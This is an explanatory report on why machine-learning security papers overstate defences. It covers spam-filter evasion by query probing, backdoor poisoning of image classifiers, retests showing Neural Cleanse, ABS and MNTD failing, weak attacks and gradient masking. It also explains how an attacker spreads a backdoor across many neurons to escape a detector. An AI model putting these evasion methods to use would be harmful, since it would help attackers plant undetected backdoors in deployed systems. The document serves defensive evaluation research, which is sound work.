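# Why machine-learning security papers leave defences untested, and how misleading detection claims cause harm

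## What a detection claim says and what it takes to test one

Machine-learning security is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of ways to stop those attacks. Many papers in the field propose a defence (any method meant to prevent, detect or undo an attack) and report how well it did in the authors' own tests. Several research groups had published methods for detecting backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model. A backdoored model handles ordinary inputs correctly, but gives the answer the attacker chose when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. In *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) complained that the field had "inadvertently ignored" whether these detection methods still worked on other data or on a model of a different design.

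Suppose a firm pays a contractor to train a model that reads traffic signs. Checking the model's accuracy will not reveal a backdoor, because a backdoored model does as well on ordinary pictures as a clean one. So the firm runs a published detector, gets the result "clean", and puts the model in a car. If the detector doesn't work on that kind of model, the result is uninformative, but the firm has stopped looking for a backdoor. Qiu and colleagues call this "false confidence". They made three well-known detectors fail, largely by varying ordinary things such as the dataset, the model's design and the training settings. *SoK* (2025), a review of backdoor defences based on more than 3,000 experiments, found that their effectiveness still varies substantially with the test set-up.

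### The parts of a claim

A detector is a defence that labels something (an input, a model, a document) as suspect or clean. The one most people use every day is a spam filter, and the early statistical filters are simple enough to take apart. In Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, the description of the commonest type comes down to one sum:

$$\text{score} = \log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(X_i \mid \text{spam})}{P(X_i \mid \text{legit})}$$

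The first term reflects how common spam is overall. Each later term is the weight of one word or other feature $X_i$. The filter learns these weights from messages that people have already sorted. They are positive for words that appear mostly in spam and negative for words that appear mostly in real mail. The filter adds up the weights and flags the message if the total exceeds a set threshold.

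The programmer Paul Graham reported results for a filter of this kind in *Better Bayesian Filtering* (2003). He received about 1,750 spams in one month, and four reached his inbox. Over a longer period he received about 7,740 legitimate emails, and the filter wrongly flagged five.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 1,746 | 4 | 1,750 | 99.8% (true positive rate) |
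| Legitimate mail | 5 | 7,735 | 7,740 | 0.06% (false positive rate) |

The true positive rate is the share of guilty cases that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. A detection claim needs both, since a filter that flags everything has a perfect true positive rate. Graham put little trust in his false positive rate of 0.06%, partly because it was based on only five errors. He had reason to be careful, because *A Plan for Spam* had reported no false positives at all a few months earlier.

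Both rates depend on the threshold. His filter gave each message a probability of being spam and flagged it above 0.9, and one of the four spams that got through had scored 0.88. A threshold of 0.85 would have caught it, along with any legitimate message that scored between 0.85 and 0.9. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a random positive case, such as a spam, scores higher than a random negative one. Suppose two spams score 0.95 and 0.88 and two legitimate messages score 0.92 and 0.10. The spam has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is what random guessing would achieve. But a mail program can't use an AUC to decide whether to flag a message. As Qiu and colleagues point out, a verdict on a single case usually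 needs a threshold, which somebody has to choose.

Another measure, the attack success rate, is the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its aim. For a spammer, this is the share of previously blocked messages that get through after rewriting. In work on backdoors, it usually means the share of inputs containing the trigger for which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. This measures how well the backdoor works, not whether a detector would find it, but a reader skimming a results table can easily mistake it for a detection rate.

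None of these numbers means much without a threat model, which states whom the defence is supposed to stop. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. It treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one a claim is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017) gives a usable example for a spam filter. The spammer wants as much spam as possible to pass as legitimate. She knows all the filter's weights and its threshold. She can add or disguise up to a fixed number of words in each spam message, but she cannot alter other people's mail or the messages from which the filter learns.

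A threat model also limits what counts as a refutation. A 2008 paper by Nelson and co-authors showed that an attacker who controls 1% of a filter's training messages can make the filter unusable. This matters to anyone buying a filter, but it does not refute a claim made under the threat model just described, because that claim never covered tampering with the training data. Carlini and colleagues likewise count a defence as broken only if the attack stays within the limits that the defence's authors stated.

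### Two questions about robustness

People who ask whether a defence is robust may want to know either whether it works in ordinary settings that its authors did not try, or whether it works against someone who has studied it and wants it to fail.

Detection rates can differ widely even when nobody is attacking the detector, as two early spam filters show. In 1998 Patrick Pantel and Dekang Lin described a Bayesian filter that caught 92% of spam and wrongly flagged 1.16% of legitimate mail. When Graham first tried the same general idea, his filter caught 99.5% of spam and wrongly flagged less than 0.03% of legitimate mail. Many people would install a filter with his figures but reject one with the earlier figures. He thought the gap arose because Pantel and Lin had trained on only 160 spams and 466 other messages, ignored the message headers, and calculated the probabilities differently. His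 own filter struggled with unsolicited offers of contract programming because he was a programmer and his real mail was full of the same words, so an accountant using the same software might never have noticed the problem.

In this report, a non-robust case is an ordinary setting, within the stated threat model, in which a defence fails even though no attacker has adapted to it. Qiu and colleagues trace such cases to a defence's unknown sensitivity to the dataset, the task, the model's design or the defence's own configuration.

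The designer of an adaptive attack starts from knowledge of the defence. Lowd and Meek tuned two kinds of spam filter on 490,000 messages that Hotmail users had sorted, and set the threshold so that each filter flagged 10% of legitimate mail. They attributed this high rate partly to users' sorting mistakes. They then worked out how many innocent-looking words a spammer would have to append to get half of the blocked spam through. A spammer with no access to the filter, who picked words common in ordinary English and rare in spam, needed 150 or fewer with the best word list. A spammer who could send test messages and see whether the filter blocked them needed 30.

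In *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2001) distinguishes reliable programs from secure ones. A reliable program has to survive "Murphy's computer", where things go wrong at random, while a secure program has to survive "Satan's computer", a phrase from Anderson and Roger Needham, where an intelligent opponent repeatedly makes things go wrong at the worst moment.

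Good results on one question do not settle the other. A filter might work well on the mail of a hundred different users and still be evaded by the first spammer who looks up its weights. Another might withstand a determined spammer on Hotmail data but misclassify a programmer's mail. The second kind of failure reflects worse on a paper. Qiu and colleagues call it unsurprising that adaptive attacks are extremely hard to defeat, and a paper that doesn't mention them may not have promised to stop them. A non-robust case like the programmer's mail is within what the paper promised, so it makes the claim false.

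### Assume the attacker knows the system

The usual argument for testing a defence against an opponent who knows how it works comes from military cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher must remain secure even if its method falls into enemy hands, so its security should lie in the key. Citizendium's *Kerckhoffs' Principle* gives Claude Shannon's shorter version, "The enemy knows the system." The principle does not require anyone to publish the method. Petitcolas, who put Kerckhoffs's articles online, explains that the designer only has to treat it as public while creating it.

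Carlini and colleagues apply this to machine learning. They think it unreasonable to assume that a defence's algorithm will stay secret. The defender may keep some small item secret, as a cryptographer keeps a key, provided it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker cannot work it out by sending queries.

A spam filter's weights look at first like a decent candidate. Graham hoped that if each user's filter learned its own weights, spammers would have to test every change by a mass mailing, which would slow them badly. The trouble is the condition about queries. Lowd and Meek describe a procedure for anyone who can run messages through the filter:

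1. Take one message that the filter passes and one that it flags.
2. Remove words from the passed message, then add words from the flagged one, a word at a time, until the verdict flips. The last two versions differ by a single word, so both probably lie close to the threshold.
3. Take the version that the filter only just flags and add dictionary words to it, one per trial. Any word that flips the verdict back is a "good" word, and the spammer keeps it.

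When a large provider uses one filter for everybody, a spammer can open an account and learn the filter's weights by testing messages on it. A spammer may have no such account for testing a truly personal filter, so there is still some hope that individual filters will help.

In the poster *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek objected to taking Kerckhoffs's principle too literally, calling it unrealistic to assume, as Dalvi and colleagues had in 2004, that the attacker has perfect knowledge of the classifier. The typical spammer surely lacks such knowledge, but the principle sets the conditions of a test rather than describing typical attackers. A defence that survives an attacker with full knowledge will also survive one with less, while the reverse does not hold. The fall from 150 words to 30 also suggests how much an attacker can do with partial knowledge.

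### Averages and worst cases

Most machine-learning research measures success by a model's average error on data set aside for testing. If $L(f(x),y)$ is the loss when the model $f$ is given an input $x$ whose right answer is $y$, this average estimates the expected loss $\mathbb{E}[L(f(x),y)]$. This is a sensible measure for a product exposed only to random variation, because failures that are rare in testing will also be rare in use.

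An attacker changes that. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails once in a billion random trials. Someone who tests it a million times has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, and will almost certainly call it sound. A spammer who finds the one message that gets through can send it to everyone. The relevant quantity is then the loss after the attacker has made the most damaging change the threat model allows:

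$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{x':\, \mathcal{D}(x,x') \le \epsilon} L(f(x'),y)\right]$$

Here $x'$ is the altered input, $\mathcal{D}$ measures its distance from the original, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. In the spam example, the budget is a number of words.

For a filter that only adds up weights, anyone who knows the weights can find the worst case exactly. Biggio and colleagues go through the words from the largest weight to the smallest, ignoring sign, inserting those that lower the score and disguising those that raise it, until they reach the limit on changes. For a modern neural network, the exact maximum is usually too hard to compute, so evaluators run the attacks they have and report the worst damage they achieved, which may be much less than the true maximum. In the Hotmail experiments, appending random dictionary words made spam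 look more like spam. A tester who tried only that would have concluded that the filters were safe from added words, although a better list of 150 or fewer could get half the blocked spam through. Carlini and colleagues describe robustness as a negative goal for this reason. Anyone proposing a defence has to show that no attack succeeds, and usually the only evidence they can offer is that they tried seriously to break it and failed.

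### The demand for security evaluation before 2018

Spam researchers were asking for such attempts well before neural networks dominated the field. Lowd and Meek wrote that most evaluations of spam filters "ignore this adversarial problem". They presented the work at a 2005 conference on email and spam, according to Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006). Over the following years, others simulated attacks on spam filters, intrusion detectors and fingerprint readers, mostly using procedures that were each built for one application and one attack.

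In a journal article first published in April 2014, Biggio and colleagues tried to turn these one-off exercises into a general method. They argued that standard testing splits one dataset into training and test parts, and so assumes that the data a system receives in use will resemble the data its designers collected. An adversary has every reason to make that assumption false. They proposed a "what-if" analysis before deployment, in which the evaluator specifies an attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, derives the best attack, alters the test data accordingly, and measures performance again as the attack grows stronger.

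One experiment compared eight spam filters with and without an attack, using two types of classifier with four vocabulary sizes each. It used 10,000 emails for training and the next 10,000 for testing. The measure was AUC restricted to false positive rates of at most 10%, because losing real mail is worse than receiving some spam. Without an attack, the eight scored almost alike, so a designer could have picked any of them. Under attack, every filter eventually failed completely, with all the test spam passing as legitimate after 30 to 50 word changes. They failed at very different speeds, though, and a logistic regression with 20,000 words did clearly better than the rest throughout, an advantage that the test without an attack had not shown.

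A second trial tested an identity check that combined a face scan with a fingerprint. Faking one was sometimes enough to pass, although many people believed that an impostor would have to fake both. At a setting where the system would accept 0.1% of impostors under the standard test, it accepted 10% of those with a perfect copy of the face and about 70% of those with a perfect copy of the fingerprint. Biggio and colleagues admit that assuming perfect copies may be too pessimistic, so these figures are better read as upper estimates than as forecasts.

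By then researchers had begun a newer line of work on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a model gets them wrong, and many proposed defences followed. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues wrote that most papers proposing such defences "are quickly shown to be incorrect".

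## Backdoor detectors that fail without a clever attacker

Qiu and colleagues retested three backdoor detectors in 2022, and most of the failures they found did not require an attacker to work at evading detection, unlike the spammers in Lowd and Meek's study, who had to work to get past a filter.

### How a backdoor gets into a model

Attackers often plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. The attacker picks a target label, say "speed limit", and a trigger, say a yellow sticker. She adds the sticker to some of the training pictures, relabels those pictures as speed limit signs, and trains the model as usual. The share of pictures she alters is the poisoning rate. The model learns to classify traffic signs, but it also learns to label any sign with the sticker as "speed limit".

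In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) planted a backdoor in a model that classifies German traffic signs, using a white square of 4 by 4 pixels as the trigger. The trigger worked on 97.4% of test pictures. The model's accuracy on ordinary pictures was 96.5%, compared with 96.8% for a clean model.

A backdoor attacker can use the same trigger, such as a sticker, on every picture, whereas an attacker using adversarial examples has to work out a new alteration for each one. But the backdoor attacker must first compromise the model. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) lists six points where this can happen: in the code, outsourced training, pretrained models, data collection, collaborative training, and after deployment. Someone who downloads a pretrained model never sees its training data, so they can examine only the finished model.

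Neural Cleanse, ABS and MNTD are all meant for that situation. The user runs the check once, before deploying the model. Each detector is supposed to catch at least the basic case, a small fixed trigger that makes the model give any input the target label, and Qiu and colleagues tested only that case. For Neural Cleanse and ABS, the trigger was a white square or triangle covering 3.5% of the picture. The pictures came from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, and GTSRB, a set of pictures of 43 kinds of German traffic sign.

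### Neural Cleanse

A trigger works as a shortcut. To make a clean model read every sign as a speed limit sign, one would have to repaint a good part of each picture, but with the sticker backdoor a few pixels are enough. Neural Cleanse searches for a label that is suspiciously cheap to reach:

1. Take one label and find the smallest patch that, pasted onto pictures of everything else, makes the model give that label.
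2. Repeat this for every label, so that each has its own patch.
3. Compare the sizes of the patches. If one is far smaller than the rest, report a backdoor with that label as its target.

The search in the first step minimises

$$\ell\big(y_t, f(A(x,m,\Delta))\big) + \lambda |m|$$

where $m$ marks the pixels that the patch covers, $\Delta$ is its colours, and $A(x,m,\Delta)$ is the picture $x$ with the patch applied. The first term is small when the model $f$ gives the target label $y_t$. The second charges for size, and the program adjusts the charge $\lambda$ as it goes so that the patch still works on more than 99% of pictures.

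For the comparison in the third step, let $L$ be the list of patch sizes. The anomaly index is

$$AI = \frac{|\min(L) - \mathrm{med}(L)|}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{med}\big(|L - \mathrm{med}(L)|\big)}$$

where med is the median. The top of the fraction is the distance from the smallest patch to the median patch, and the bottom is based on the typical distance. The constant 1.4826 converts that typical distance into a standard deviation, assuming the sizes follow a normal distribution. Wang and colleagues treat an index above 2 as a sign of a backdoor, because under that assumption an ordinary value would land so far out less than 5% of the time.

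Suppose five labels need patches of 12, 60, 70, 75 and 90 pixels. The median is 70, the distances from it are 58, 10, 0, 5 and 20, and the median distance is 10. The index for the first label is 58 / (1.4826 × 10), or about 3.9, so the detector flags the model as backdoored. If the first label had needed 55 pixels, its index would have been about 1.0 and the detector would have passed the model as clean.

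Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models, with between 10 and 2,622 labels, and their clean counterparts. The index was above 3 for every backdoored model and below 2 for every clean one.

#### Two labels

Now suppose the model has only two labels, such as spam and legitimate mail, with patch sizes $t_1 < t_2$. The median of two numbers is halfway between them, so both lie at the same distance from it:

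$$|t_1 - \mathrm{med}| = |t_2 - \mathrm{med}| = \frac{t_2 - t_1}{2}$$

This distance is the top of the fraction. It is also the median distance at the bottom, so the two cancel:

$$AI = \frac{(t_2 - t_1)/2}{1.4826 \times (t_2 - t_1)/2} = \frac{1}{1.4826} \approx 0.67$$

The patch sizes have dropped out. Patches of 12 and 90 pixels give 0.67, and so do patches of 88 and 90. Since 0.67 is below 2, Neural Cleanse passes every two-label model as clean. (If the two patches happen to be exactly equal, the index is 0/0 and there is no verdict at all.)

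A user who gets this verdict will think that the program looked for a shortcut and found none. The program may well have found one, since a 12-pixel patch would appear in its intermediate output, but the last step discards that information. A user who put the chance of a backdoor at one in twenty before running the program should therefore keep the same estimate afterwards.

The method does little better with three labels. A backdoored model with patches of 12, 70 and 90 pixels gets an index of 1.96, just below the threshold, while a clean model with patches of 50, 70 and 75 pixels would get 2.7 and be wrongly flagged. Qiu and colleagues warn more generally against using the method on models with few labels.

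On a strict reading, the two-label case does not refute the original claim, because Wang and colleagues assumed that most labels are uninfected, and in a two-label model with one infected label only half are. But they justified this assumption by saying that an attacker who plants many backdoors risks being caught, and few readers would infer from this that Neural Cleanse cannot detect a single backdoor in a two-label model. Specialists knew about the limitation before 2022. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019), which introduced MNTD, listed Neural Cleanse as unable to handle such models, and Qiu and colleagues later proved it.

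#### Deeper networks

The proof does not cover models with many labels, so Qiu and colleagues tested those experimentally. They used four networks deeper than those in the original tests, which had at most 16 layers, and trained one clean and one backdoored model for each combination of network and image dataset. The trigger worked more than 99% of the time in every backdoored model.

| Network | Layers | Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 | Neural Cleanse on GTSRB |
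|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 19 | Right about both models | Flagged both |
| ResNet101 | 101 | Passed both | Flagged both |
| Inceptionv4 | 150 | Passed both | Passed both |
| ResNeXt152 | 152 | Passed both | Passed both |

The detector missed five of the eight backdoored models and wrongly flagged two of the eight clean ones. Overall, the gap in the index between the clean and the backdoored model shrank as the networks got deeper.

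The patches suggest why. In the deeper networks, the patch for the target label tended to look like the target object instead of the white square or triangle. *ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) had reported the same problem in a 19-layer network where the trigger was a yellow rectangle and the target label was "airplane". Depending on its random starting point, Neural Cleanse produced something close to the rectangle 60% of the time and something like an aircraft wing the other 40%. The result of a single run therefore depends partly on chance, which also weakens the evidence in the table, because it has only one backdoored model for each combination.

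Suppose a firm buys a traffic-sign model and receives the backdoored Inceptionv4. The model classifies 98.7% of ordinary signs correctly, against 99.1% for the clean version, but a white triangle in the corner makes it give the attacker's answer 99.35% of the time. Neural Cleanse returns an index below 2, which counts as "clean", and the firm concludes that the model has no small trigger of this sort. But five of the eight backdoored models in this test got a "clean" verdict, as did six of the eight clean ones. If those proportions held in general (and eight is a very small sample), a firm that started with a 10% suspicion of a backdoor should lower it only to about 8.5%.

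Wang and colleagues knew that some people were getting poor results. They write on their GitHub code page that they have noticed several cases of "incorrect configuration", and they offer to help users find the correct one. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists the last change to that code as February 2020, so the note cannot be a reply to Qiu and colleagues, although bad configuration might explain some of what Qiu and colleagues saw. The advice is also hard for ordinary users to act on, because they would need some models they already knew were backdoored to notice that detection is poor, and they have only one model, which they know nothing about.

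### ABS

ABS stands for Artificial Brain Stimulation. A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons, each of which outputs a number called its activation. Liu and colleagues reasoned that training a network on many pictures with the same sticker and the same label would cause one or a few neurons to represent the sticker. They expected that whenever the activation of these neurons reached a certain range, the model would give the target label regardless of the rest of the picture.

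To find such neurons, the program runs the model on one clean picture per label. It then varies the activation of one neuron at a time, holding the others in its layer fixed, and records how each label's score changes. In Liu and colleagues' example, a neuron normally has an activation of 20, and raising it to 70 sharply increases the score for "car". The program keeps the ten neurons that most strongly and consistently raise one particular label's score.

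A neuron unrelated to any backdoor can also behave like this if it represents a very distinctive feature. So for each of the ten neurons, the program tries to construct a small patch that raises that neuron's activation without changing its neighbours'. This is usually difficult in a clean model, because neurons tend to respond to the same parts of a picture. If the program finds a patch, it tests it on pictures it held back. If the model assigns the target label to enough of them, the program reports the model as backdoored.

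All of this assumes that pushing a single neuron is enough to bring out the target label. Liu and colleagues stated the assumption openly and warned that it might not hold in new settings. In their own tests it held up very well. They used 177 backdoored and 144 clean models, of seven different designs. Patches from the backdoored models mostly flipped 90% to 100% of the held-back pictures, while the highest figure for any clean model was 80%. (High scores like that were rare among clean models. Some of the patches behind them looked like deer antlers, which a few models had apparently learned to treat as near-proof of a deer.)

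Qiu and colleagues trained a 16-layer and an 18-layer network on each of their two picture sets, with poisoning rates of 50%, 11%, 1.5% and zero. The trigger worked over 99% of the time in every backdoored model. ABS could detect the backdoor when half the training pictures carried the trigger. At 11% it missed the backdoor, and its patches did about as well as patches from clean models, so lowering the cut-off would not have helped. An attacker would normally poison even less, a few per cent of the data or under 1%.

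They suggest that heavy poisoning concentrates the backdoor in a few neurons, while lighter poisoning spreads it over many that have to act together. If this conjecture is right, the assumption behind ABS fails for the backdoors that a user is most likely to meet. She can't tell how heavily the training data was poisoned, because she never sees it. A "clean" result might therefore mean that the model has no backdoor, or that it has one and the attacker poisoned the data only lightly.

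The two papers are hard to reconcile, though. Liu and colleagues also used poisoning rates of 1%, 9% and 50% for most of their triggers, but reported only one score for each set of three models. Qiu and colleagues suspected that it was the best of the three. Yet Liu and colleagues also plotted the scores of what they said were all their CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign models, and wrote that the scores of the backdoored models were clearly separate from those of the clean ones. If the plot does include every model, ABS detected backdoors at a poisoning rate of 1% in Liu and colleagues' tests but missed them at 11% in Qiu and colleagues' tests.

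Several differences might account for this. Most of Liu and colleagues' triggers covered about 6% of the picture, not 3.5%. They called a model backdoored when one neuron's patch did unusually well compared with those of 100 randomly chosen neurons, whereas Qiu and colleagues took a fixed cut-off of 88% from the published code. That code, on GitHub, comes in two versions, one strengthened for the TrojAI backdoor-detection competition, and Qiu and colleagues don't say which one they reproduced. The 11% result is best treated as one team's finding until somebody trains models at several poisoning rates and publishes a separate score for each.

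In a second test they went back to a poisoning rate of 50%, where ABS works. This time they trained the backdoor into a clean model while changing no weight by more than 0.01, which forces the backdoor to spread over many neurons. The trigger still worked on more than 99.7% of pictures. ABS gave the backdoored and clean models nearly equal scores. For the 16-layer network, the clean model even scored higher on both picture sets (0.58 against 0.56 on CIFAR-10, and 0.33 against 0.31 on GTSRB).

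Qiu and colleagues count this as another non-robust case, but it looks much more like an adaptive attack. An attacker would limit the weights this way deliberately, to escape a detector that searches for a few heavily altered neurons.

### MNTD

Xu and colleagues took a different approach in MNTD, short for Meta Neural Trojan Detection ("Trojan" is another word for a backdoor). They didn't specify what the mark of a backdoor is. They trained a classifier to recognise one from examples, much as a spam filter learns from sorted mail, except that each example is an entire neural network:

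1. Train 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored models for the task in question. These are the shadow models. Each backdoored one gets a random trigger, target label and poisoning rate.
2. Feed the same ten inputs to every shadow model and string its outputs together into one long list of numbers. Train a small network, the meta-classifier, to give high scores to the lists from backdoored models. The same training also adjusts the ten inputs to make them as revealing as possible.
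3. Feed the ten inputs to the suspect model and read off its score.

For a simple digit-recognition task, the first two steps took about 14 hours on one graphics card. After that, checking a model took a few thousandths of a second.

The average AUC was over 97%. Xu and colleagues tested the method on triggers, attack methods and network designs that the meta-classifier had not been trained on. They also tested it against an attacker who knew the whole system. That attacker beat the basic version every time, so they built a randomised version, which still reached an AUC of about 90%. This was much more testing than many papers report, but it didn't reveal either of the problems that Qiu and colleagues later reported.

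#### The missing threshold

A buyer checking one model needs a threshold, whatever the AUC. According to Qiu and colleagues, the paper doesn't explain how to choose one, and the published code uses the median score of the models under test. The experiments tested 256 clean and 256 backdoored models, so the median fell between the two groups whenever the ranking was good.

This rule makes little sense outside the experiment, because it requires a batch of models and assumes that half of them have backdoors. Xu and colleagues themselves say that the models on offer are benign in most cases. The rule would flag about fifty models in a batch of a hundred, even if only one had a backdoor.

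Qiu and colleagues therefore fixed the threshold in advance, at the median score of the shadow models used in training. They did this with five meta-classifiers for CIFAR-10 and five for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Accuracy on the test models ranged from 49.8% to 52.5%, while random guessing would give 50%.

Some invented scores show how this can happen even when the ranking is perfect:

| | Clean models | Backdoored models |
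|---|---|---|
| Shadow models | −6, −5 | −4, −3 |
| Models under test | 13, 14 | 17, 18 |

The median of the shadow scores is −4.5. Both backdoored test models score higher than both clean ones, so the AUC is 1. But all four score far above −4.5, so the detector flags them all, including the two clean ones.

The real scores shifted in the same direction. For one of the digit meta-classifiers, the median score was −4.7 for the shadow models and 15.7 for a set of test models. In all ten cases the threshold fixed in advance was below the median test score, which suggests that the detector was flagging nearly every model as backdoored. Here the user would make the opposite mistake from the earlier ones and throw away good models. Once he noticed that nothing ever passed, he would probably ignore the detector even when it was right.

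#### Sensitivity to training

The scores shift because the shadow models are deliberately trained on only 2% of the training data. The clean shadow models for CIFAR-10 classify 39% of pictures correctly, compared with 61% for the clean models under test. Qiu and colleagues found that the score tends to rise as a model gets better trained, whether or not it has a backdoor.

This can ruin the ranking as well as the threshold. When they doubled the training of the clean CIFAR-10 models from four passes through the data to eight, but not that of the backdoored ones, the AUC for one type of trigger fell from 96% to 50%. In a test closer to real use, they trained 20 clean and 20 backdoored models of an 11-layer design for 50 passes each, and the AUC was 43%. With 100 passes for the clean models, it was 13%, so a clean model looked more suspicious than a backdoored one about 87% of the time.

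Training only the clean models for longer is a rather harsh test, because it creates a difference between the two groups that has nothing to do with backdoors. The 43% matters more, since both groups had equal training. Even that test changed two things at once, because the shadow models also had a different design from the models under test. Xu and colleagues had reported AUCs of 81% to 90% on unfamiliar designs, but they trained their shadow models on five other designs, not just one. The 50% accuracy came from setting the threshold at the median of the shadow scores, and another rule for setting it in advance might do better.

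Qiu and colleagues also object that a user with the skill and hardware for 14 hours of shadow training could train the model himself, which they say takes about an hour for a common 50-layer network. That is fair for a user who outsources training and has all the data. Xu and colleagues had other users in mind, such as one with too little data to train a good model, or a marketplace that checks many models for the same task and can spread the shadow training time across them.

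### How far the retests can be trusted

None of the picture sets had more than 43 labels or pictures larger than 32 by 32 pixels, whereas some of Wang and colleagues' original tests used face pictures of 224 by 224 pixels and thousands of labels. Qiu and colleagues also tested only three of the many existing detectors, which they chose for their influence. They reproduced each one from its published code, so some of the failures could be configuration errors of the kind Wang and colleagues describe. These doubts don't apply to the two-label result, which follows from algebra that anybody can check.

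Qiu and colleagues rank Neural Cleanse as the most robust of the three because it "can work in common cases under its threat model".

Tests by other teams disagree about how common those cases are. Using a 19-layer network and CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse caught every backdoor whose trigger covered 4% of the picture or less, and none whose trigger covered more than 6%. This agrees with the one correct result in the table above. But Xu and colleagues, using a shallower network and triggers of at most 5 by 5 pixels (about 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 picture), measured an AUC of 54% on CIFAR-10, little better than guessing, and 92% on handwritten digits. Both teams were promoting a competing detector, so they had some interest in poor results for Neural Cleanse, but that can't explain why their results differ.

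The number of clean pictures the defender has might explain part of it. Liu and colleagues report that for triggers covering 6% of a CIFAR-10 picture, Neural Cleanse succeeded about 67% of the time with all 50,000 training pictures and 20% of the time with ten. Somebody checking a downloaded model may well have only ten.

The journal version of the retest, *Toward a Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2023), adds a fourth detector, SCAn, which inspects data instead of the finished model. It names five factors behind the failures: two-label models, the poisoning rate, the complexity of the network, verdicts on a single model, and sensitivity to settings. The backdoor with limited weights is not among them. Users can check how many labels and layers their model has, but only the attacker knows the poisoning rate. All four detectors date from 2019 to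 2021, so their failures don't show that current detectors fail, although the results of the 2025 review *SoK* suggest that the problem persists.

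## Weak attacks that make a defence look strong

Most of the backdoor detectors' failures came from ordinary changes of setting. With defences against adversarial examples, the problem is often that the attack used in testing is weak. Researchers who test such a defence have to attack it themselves, so its score depends partly on how skilled they are at attacking it.

### Measured robustness is an upper bound

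A model's robust accuracy is the share of inputs that it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack the threat model allows. Testers usually have to make do with the attacks they can run, and none of these can do more damage than the strongest one:

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}}\ \text{accuracy under attack } a$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of attacks tried. Adding an attack can lower the right-hand side but never raise it. If every attack is weak, the right-hand side may be 80% while the true figure is zero.

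Testers can tighten the bound by counting a picture as safe only if every attack on it fails, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner recommend in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). Suppose one attack fools the model on pictures 1 to 4 out of ten and another fools it on pictures 3 to 6. The model's accuracy is 60% under either attack alone, but both attacks fail on only four pictures, so the bound is 40%.

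The error from using a weak attack differs from ordinary sampling error. A model's average loss on fresh test data may be too high or too low, and more data brings it closer to the true value. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that the loss under a particular attack always understates the worst-case loss. They call the gap between the two the model's "obscurity" to that attack, and running the same attack on more images will not close it.

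The gap can be very large. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, retested an ensemble, a group of networks trained to differ from one another so that a single alteration would not fool them all. Its designers reported 48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could change each pixel's brightness by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their attack altered each picture in ten small steps. Tramèr and colleagues kept the model and the budget and improved the attack a little at a time:

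| Attack | Accuracy that remained |
|---|---|
| Original attack, ten steps | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three tries per picture | 7% |
| A different kind of attack added | 5% |
| Several tries with the added attack | 0% |

Using more than 250 steps made no difference. The figure settled at 10% because that particular attack had reached its limit, but a careful tester could have mistaken it for the true figure.

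### Gradient masking

Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, which gives the direction in which a tiny change to the input raises the model's loss fastest. The attacker takes a small step in that direction, trims the result if it exceeds the perturbation budget, and repeats:

$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x} L(x_i, y))\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and Proj does the trimming. The method works well as long as the gradient points somewhere useful.

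Take a classifier whose input is a single number between 0 and 1. It computes the score $x - 0.45$ and answers "dog" if the score is above zero and "cat" otherwise. At 0.43 the answer is "cat". The gradient is 1, so the attacker steps upwards, passes 0.45 and gets "dog". Now add a defence that rounds the input to one decimal before the classifier sees it:

| Input | After rounding | Score | Answer |
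|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 0.4 | −0.05 | cat |
| 0.43 | 0.4 | −0.05 | cat |
| 0.44 | 0.4 | −0.05 | cat |
| 0.46 | 0.5 | 0.05 | dog |
| 0.53 | 0.5 | 0.05 | dog |

Inputs near 0.43 all round to 0.4, so the score is flat there and the gradient is zero. The attacker's input is still 0.43 after a thousand steps, and the tester reports that the classifier is safe at this input for changes of up to 0.1. But adding 0.03 gives 0.46, which rounds to 0.5 and changes the classifier's answer.

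The rounding in this example adds no security, because the classifier gives the same answer with or without it for every input except exactly 0.45. An attacker who ignored gradients and guessed at random within the budget, between 0.33 and 0.53, would succeed 40% of the time.

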